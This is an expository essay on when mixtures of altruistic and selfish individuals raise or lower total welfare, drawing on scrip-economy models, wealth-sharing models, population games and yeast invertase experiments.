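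### Two different curves

Suppose again that everyone believes their help does 50 percent more good than it does. Each act of help brings someone else 10, and the helper's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Someone with a weight of θ helps whenever the loss is at most 15θ. If everyone has the same weight, the average net gain per chance to help peaks at 2.5 when θ is 2/3 and falls to about 1.9 when θ is 1.

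In a mix of impartial people and selfish people, who never help, each impartial person adds an average gain of 1.9 per chance, however many others there are. The total rises in a straight line with the share of impartial people, so it is highest when everyone is impartial. The total follows a straight line whenever people decide separately and their choices don't affect one another, so no mix of two types can have a higher total than both extremes. The average weight is a poor guide to the total. If everyone has a weight of one half, the gain per chance is 2.3, but if half the people are impartial and half are selfish, it is only 0.9.

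The reverse can happen too. Della and Jim do best if exactly one of them sells a treasure to buy the other a present, but if they are equally altruistic and can't talk, they have no way to decide which of them should sell.

| Couple | Average total welfare |
|---|---|
| Both selfish | 0 |
| Both with a weight of 1/2 | 0.74 |
| Both impartial | 1.33 |
| One selfish, one impartial | 4 |

When both spouses care about each other to the same degree, more concern never lowers the couple's average total, so partial selfishness does no better than impartiality. But a couple with one selfish and one impartial spouse does three times as well as a couple with two impartial spouses, because the selfish spouse never sells and the impartial spouse, knowing this, always does. If people married at random and knew their spouse's type, the average would peak at 2.4 per couple when 60 percent of people were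 impartial.

The selfish spouse's motives are useful here only because they settle who should sell, and a convention would do that just as well.

### An economy run on tokens

Parents who worked on Capitol Hill in Washington once formed a babysitting co-op and paid each other in half-hour coupons. When coupons were scarce, couples saved them and stayed at home, so nobody could earn more. The co-op issued extra coupons and couples started going out again. Eventually most couples had so many that they saw no need to babysit, and anyone who wanted an evening out couldn't find a sitter.

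Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, model economies in which members occasionally need a favour, such as a file from somebody else's computer, and pay one token for it. The recipient gains 1 unit of utility and the helper loses, say, 0.1. Ordinary members offer to help only while they hold fewer than a certain number of tokens. Altruists always offer, even to someone who can't pay.

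Adding altruists has the same effect as adding tokens. People who may get help for nothing have less need to save tokens, so they stop working sooner. Ordinary members still gain from the free help until there are too many altruists. Tokens are then worth so little that no ordinary member will work for them, and the token economy collapses.

Kash and colleagues give an example in which each member makes about one request a day and can meet 1 percent of other people's requests. With more than 1,145 altruists, no ordinary member has any reason to work for tokens, whatever the size of the network. The chance that no altruist can meet a given request is then about one in 100,000, so even a lifetime's supply of tokens would be worth less than the 0.1 units of utility a helper loses by doing one favour.

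By that stage, though, the altruists are meeting nearly every request. The worst outcome comes with fewer altruists, when there are enough to make tokens worthless but too few to replace the work that tokens used to buy. For example, suppose that 5 percent of people have no token when they need one, and that the economy collapses when altruists meet 30 percent of requests.

| Share of requests that altruists meet | Ordinary members' gain per request | The same, less the altruists' effort |
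|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 30%, just before the collapse | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 30%, just after the collapse | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Kash and colleagues measure welfare as in the middle column, which leaves out the altruists, because they want to know how altruists affect everyone else. With these numbers, welfare is highest on either measure when altruists do all the work. The collapse is a sharp fall in welfare that happens before there are enough altruists to do that. It is a reason to prefer a mixture only if the society can't find enough altruists to get past it.

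The organiser can also prevent the collapse by withdrawing tokens as the number of altruists grows, or by charging more tokens for each favour. Kash and colleagues show that welfare then keeps rising with the share of altruists, even past the point where the economy would otherwise have collapsed. The collapse therefore comes from keeping a token supply that suited a more selfish population.

They find that hoarders, who collect tokens for their own sake, have the opposite effect. Hoarders take tokens out of circulation, which makes ordinary members worse off if the supply stays the same. But a hoarder will always work for one more token, so a few hoarders are enough to keep tokens from becoming worthless. This makes the economy more stable and lets the organiser safely issue more tokens.

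### Sharing good and bad luck

Societies also differ in what they do when someone is ruined. *A Tale of Two (and More) Altruists* (De Bruyne, Randon-Furling and Redner, 2021) models people whose wealth moves up and down at random. Among individualists, anyone whose wealth reaches zero drops out. Among altruists, whenever someone reaches zero, everyone pools their wealth and divides it equally, until there is almost nothing left to divide. The model compares two uniform societies rather than different mixtures of altruists and individualists, but it shows how much the judgment of which society does better depends on the measure used.

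Sharing doesn't change the total, so average wealth is the same in both societies. The number of people who escape ruin is not. For 16 people who start with equal wealth, the formulas of De Bruyne and colleagues give these results at an early and a late date:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given individualist is still solvent | 50% | 10% |
| Average number of individualists still solvent | 8 | 1.6 |
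| Average number of altruists still solvent | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| Chance that at least one individualist is solvent | nearly 100% | 81% |
| Chance that the altruists are solvent | 99% | 38% |

More altruists survive, but at the later date the individualists are more likely to have at least one survivor. The results for typical wealth are also mixed. The altruists typically last 16 times as long as an ordinary individualist, but the luckiest individualist typically lasts about 160 times as long and ends up with most of the society's wealth. De Bruyne and colleagues conclude that it is better to be an average altruist than an average individualist.

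Altruists still become poorer over time. In a society of two, when one person is ruined, the other needs twice their starting wealth for sharing to put both back where they began. The other person has that much on average, but only because rare fortunes raise the average, and about 70 percent of the time they have less. Each rescue therefore cuts typical wealth by about 29 percent. The model assumes that the prospect of rescue doesn't make anyone careless.

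McKean and Shepp (2005), in *The Advantage of Capitalism vs. Socialism Depends on the Criterion*, ask whether a government should give tax breaks to the richer or the weaker of two companies. Their answer depends on whether the government wants to maximise the chance that both survive forever or the average number that do. Tang and Tsai (2015), in *Optimal Surviving Strategy for Drifted Brownian Motions with Absorption*, study how to divide a fixed amount of help among many people. They prove that giving all of it to whoever is nearest to ruin would let about 226 people out of 10,000 survive forever, and that no other way of dividing it would save many more.

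*The effectiveness of altruistic lobbying* (Chebotarev, Lezina and colleagues, 2013) simulates a society in which some members are egoists and others are altruists. Its 100 members vote on 500 proposals, each of which randomly raises or lowers each member's wealth, and members who run out of money drop out. Egoists vote for proposals that make them richer. Altruists vote for proposals that raise the combined wealth of a chosen number of the poorest members, even when the altruists themselves lose money.

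When proposals are neutral on average and altruists support only the very poorest, a few altruists do more good than many, because the votes of many altruists ruin people just above the group they protect. If they support the poorer half instead, and everyone starts with little, the number of survivors grows until there are about 40 altruists and then levels off. When proposals are harmful on average and people start with little, the best result comes from 60 altruists who support the poorest 80 members. The damage in the first case therefore occurs because the altruists ignore most of society, which makes them far from impartial.

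### When adding altruists lowers welfare

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) ask when altruists can leave a population worse off than if everyone were selfish, as can happen in traffic with both altruistic and selfish drivers. In their model, people meet at random and either cooperate or defect. Average welfare, W, depends on the share u of people who cooperate. Selfish people do whatever benefits them most, while altruists do whatever raises W.

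Hill and colleagues prove that this harm is possible only if W is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a valley. Altruists choose by the slope of the graph where they are, which takes them towards the top if the graph is shaped like a hill. In a valley, the first few cooperators lower the total, and cooperation helps only once many people are already cooperating.

In one of their examples, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. Average welfare is then

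W = 18u² − 17u + 20.

| Share who cooperate | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 25% | 16.9 |
| 47% | 16.0 |
| 60% | 16.3 |
| 94% | 20 |
| 100% | 21 |

Selfish people always defect here. If fewer than 47 percent of people are altruists, the altruists defect too, and welfare stays at 20. With more altruists, there are three possible equilibria: everyone defects, all the altruists cooperate, or exactly 47 percent of the population cooperates, which is where welfare is lowest. Hill and colleagues judge each population by its worst equilibrium, so they report a loss of 20 percent.

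That equilibrium is unstable, because if slightly more altruists cooperated, the rest would want to join them. But the harm doesn't depend on that equilibrium. If 60 percent of people are altruists and all of them cooperate, welfare is 16.3, and if one altruist alone stopped cooperating, it would fall further. Welfare would return to 20 only if they all stopped together.

If everyone had the same altruism weight, the only stable results in this game would be 20 and 21, so the dip occurs only in the mixed society. The dip is a reason to avoid certain mixtures, but not to keep some people selfish, because it disappears when everyone is impartial.

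In their other example, the graph of welfare against the share of cooperators is hill-shaped. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 6. Welfare is 2 when everyone defects and peaks at 3.125 when 75 percent cooperate. It rises as altruists replace selfish people, until altruists make up 75 percent. Any additional altruists defect, because cooperating would lower the total. A quarter of this society can therefore be selfish without lowering total welfare, though at the peak defectors average 5 and cooperators only 2.5.

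### Yeast that grows best in a mixture

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found a similar peak in laboratory yeast. Some yeast cells secrete invertase, an enzyme that breaks sucrose (table sugar) into glucose and fructose. Nearby cells can absorb these simpler sugars without making the enzyme themselves. Making invertase slows a cell's growth, and when there was no sucrose to break down, non-producers grew about 4 percent faster than producers. But on sucrose, a population of producers grew about 20 percent faster than a population of non-producers.

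The researchers then put the two kinds on plates of sucrose, with the share of producers ranging from none to all in steps of 20 percentage points. They counted the cells once the sugar had run out. The count was highest on plates that had started with both kinds.

The researchers' explanation is that a population of only producers releases glucose in a large, short burst, and yeast uses glucose wastefully when it is abundant. With some non-producers present, glucose appears more slowly and more of it turns into new cells. Producers also keep making the enzyme after the sucrose is gone, because their output depends on the glucose level, not the remaining sucrose. The peak vanished when the researchers provided very little sucrose, which removes most of the waste, and when they shook the cells thoroughly in flasks so that they all shared the sugar equally. In a computer model, it also vanished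 if cells made the enzyme only when there was sucrose to break down.

MacLean and colleagues' condition for such a peak is that a producer and a non-producer together do better than two producers. The hill-shaped example meets this condition, since 1 + 6 is more than 3 + 3.

This is weak evidence about human welfare. The number of cells on a plate doesn't measure how well anyone's life goes, and the experiment varied only what the cells do, because yeast cells have no altruism weight to vary. If people were in the same position, an impartial society could reach the best number of producers by having some members stop producing, as the extra altruists do in the hill-shaped example. But they would need to know when to stop, which the yeast cells can't detect.

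Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, argue that the words "cooperator" and "cheater" are misleading here. About 99 percent of the enzyme's benefit drifts away from the cell that made it, but the remaining 1 percent lets producers grow considerably faster than non-producers when producers are rare and sucrose is the only food. The two kinds can live together because they grow at different rates, so there may be no social dilemma to explain.

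### Do such mixtures last?

The mixture that is best for a population may not be the one that lasts. In the yeast experiments, producers and non-producers grew equally fast when producers made up between 38 and 46 percent of the cells, depending on how well the researchers had mixed them. Producers grew faster than non-producers below that share and more slowly above it, so a population would tend to return to it. MacLean and colleagues' model predicts that this mixture does better than producers alone, but not as well as the best mixture.

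The society of couples would do worse. On average, an impartial spouse gets 0.67 with an impartial partner and loses 2 with a selfish one. A selfish spouse gets 6 with an impartial partner and 0 with a selfish one. Selfish spouses do better than impartial ones with either kind of partner, so if people gradually copied whoever was most successful, altruism would disappear and the average total would fall from 2.4 to 0.

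Altruists can last if being known as an altruist brings them better treatment. A colleague who expects me to work hard may work harder too, and I may gain more from that than I lose through my extra effort. But this requires others to recognise altruists. When people can't tell what strangers care about, and meet them at random in a large population, selfishness tends to win.

In *Altruism and welfare when preferences are endogenous*, Poulsen and Poulsen (2009) find that altruism survives whenever people can observe each other's preferences well enough. Altruists can coexist with materialists, who care only about their own gains, and reciprocators, who cooperate with those who cooperate. In *Endogenous Preferences and Social-Dilemma Institutions*, they find that selfish, altruistic and reciprocal people coexist under a wide range of institutions. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides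 a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) also models how concern for others evolves among people who choose rationally, and presents reciprocity between them as a way out of social dilemmas.

Altruists can nevertheless undermine cooperation between reciprocal people. Poulsen and Poulsen (2010), in *Prisoner’s Dilemma payoffs and the evolution of co-operative preferences*, conclude that altruists threaten this cooperation more than selfish people do. In their model, two reciprocal people can fail to cooperate because neither is sure of the other.

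The prisoner's dilemma from Dubey and Tauman shows how this could happen. Players lose 3 each if both cooperate and 5 each if both defect. Suppose two reciprocal players cooperate 80 percent of the time, so each loses 3.4 on average. A selfish player who joins them always meets defection and loses 5, while an altruist always meets cooperation and loses only 3, so altruists spread. Once there are enough altruists, selfish players can exploit them and lose only 1 each time. Povey found that punishment can make it still harder for altruism to last.

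A lasting mixture of altruists and selfish people is therefore not necessarily desirable. In the 2009 model, any policy that increases the share of altruists makes society more prosperous. Poulsen and Poulsen also find that such a policy can lower some people's subjective welfare, which depends on what they care about as well as what they have. But if prosperity is a fair measure of how well people's own lives go, a rise in altruism still raises total welfare, even when it leaves some people less satisfied with how others fare.
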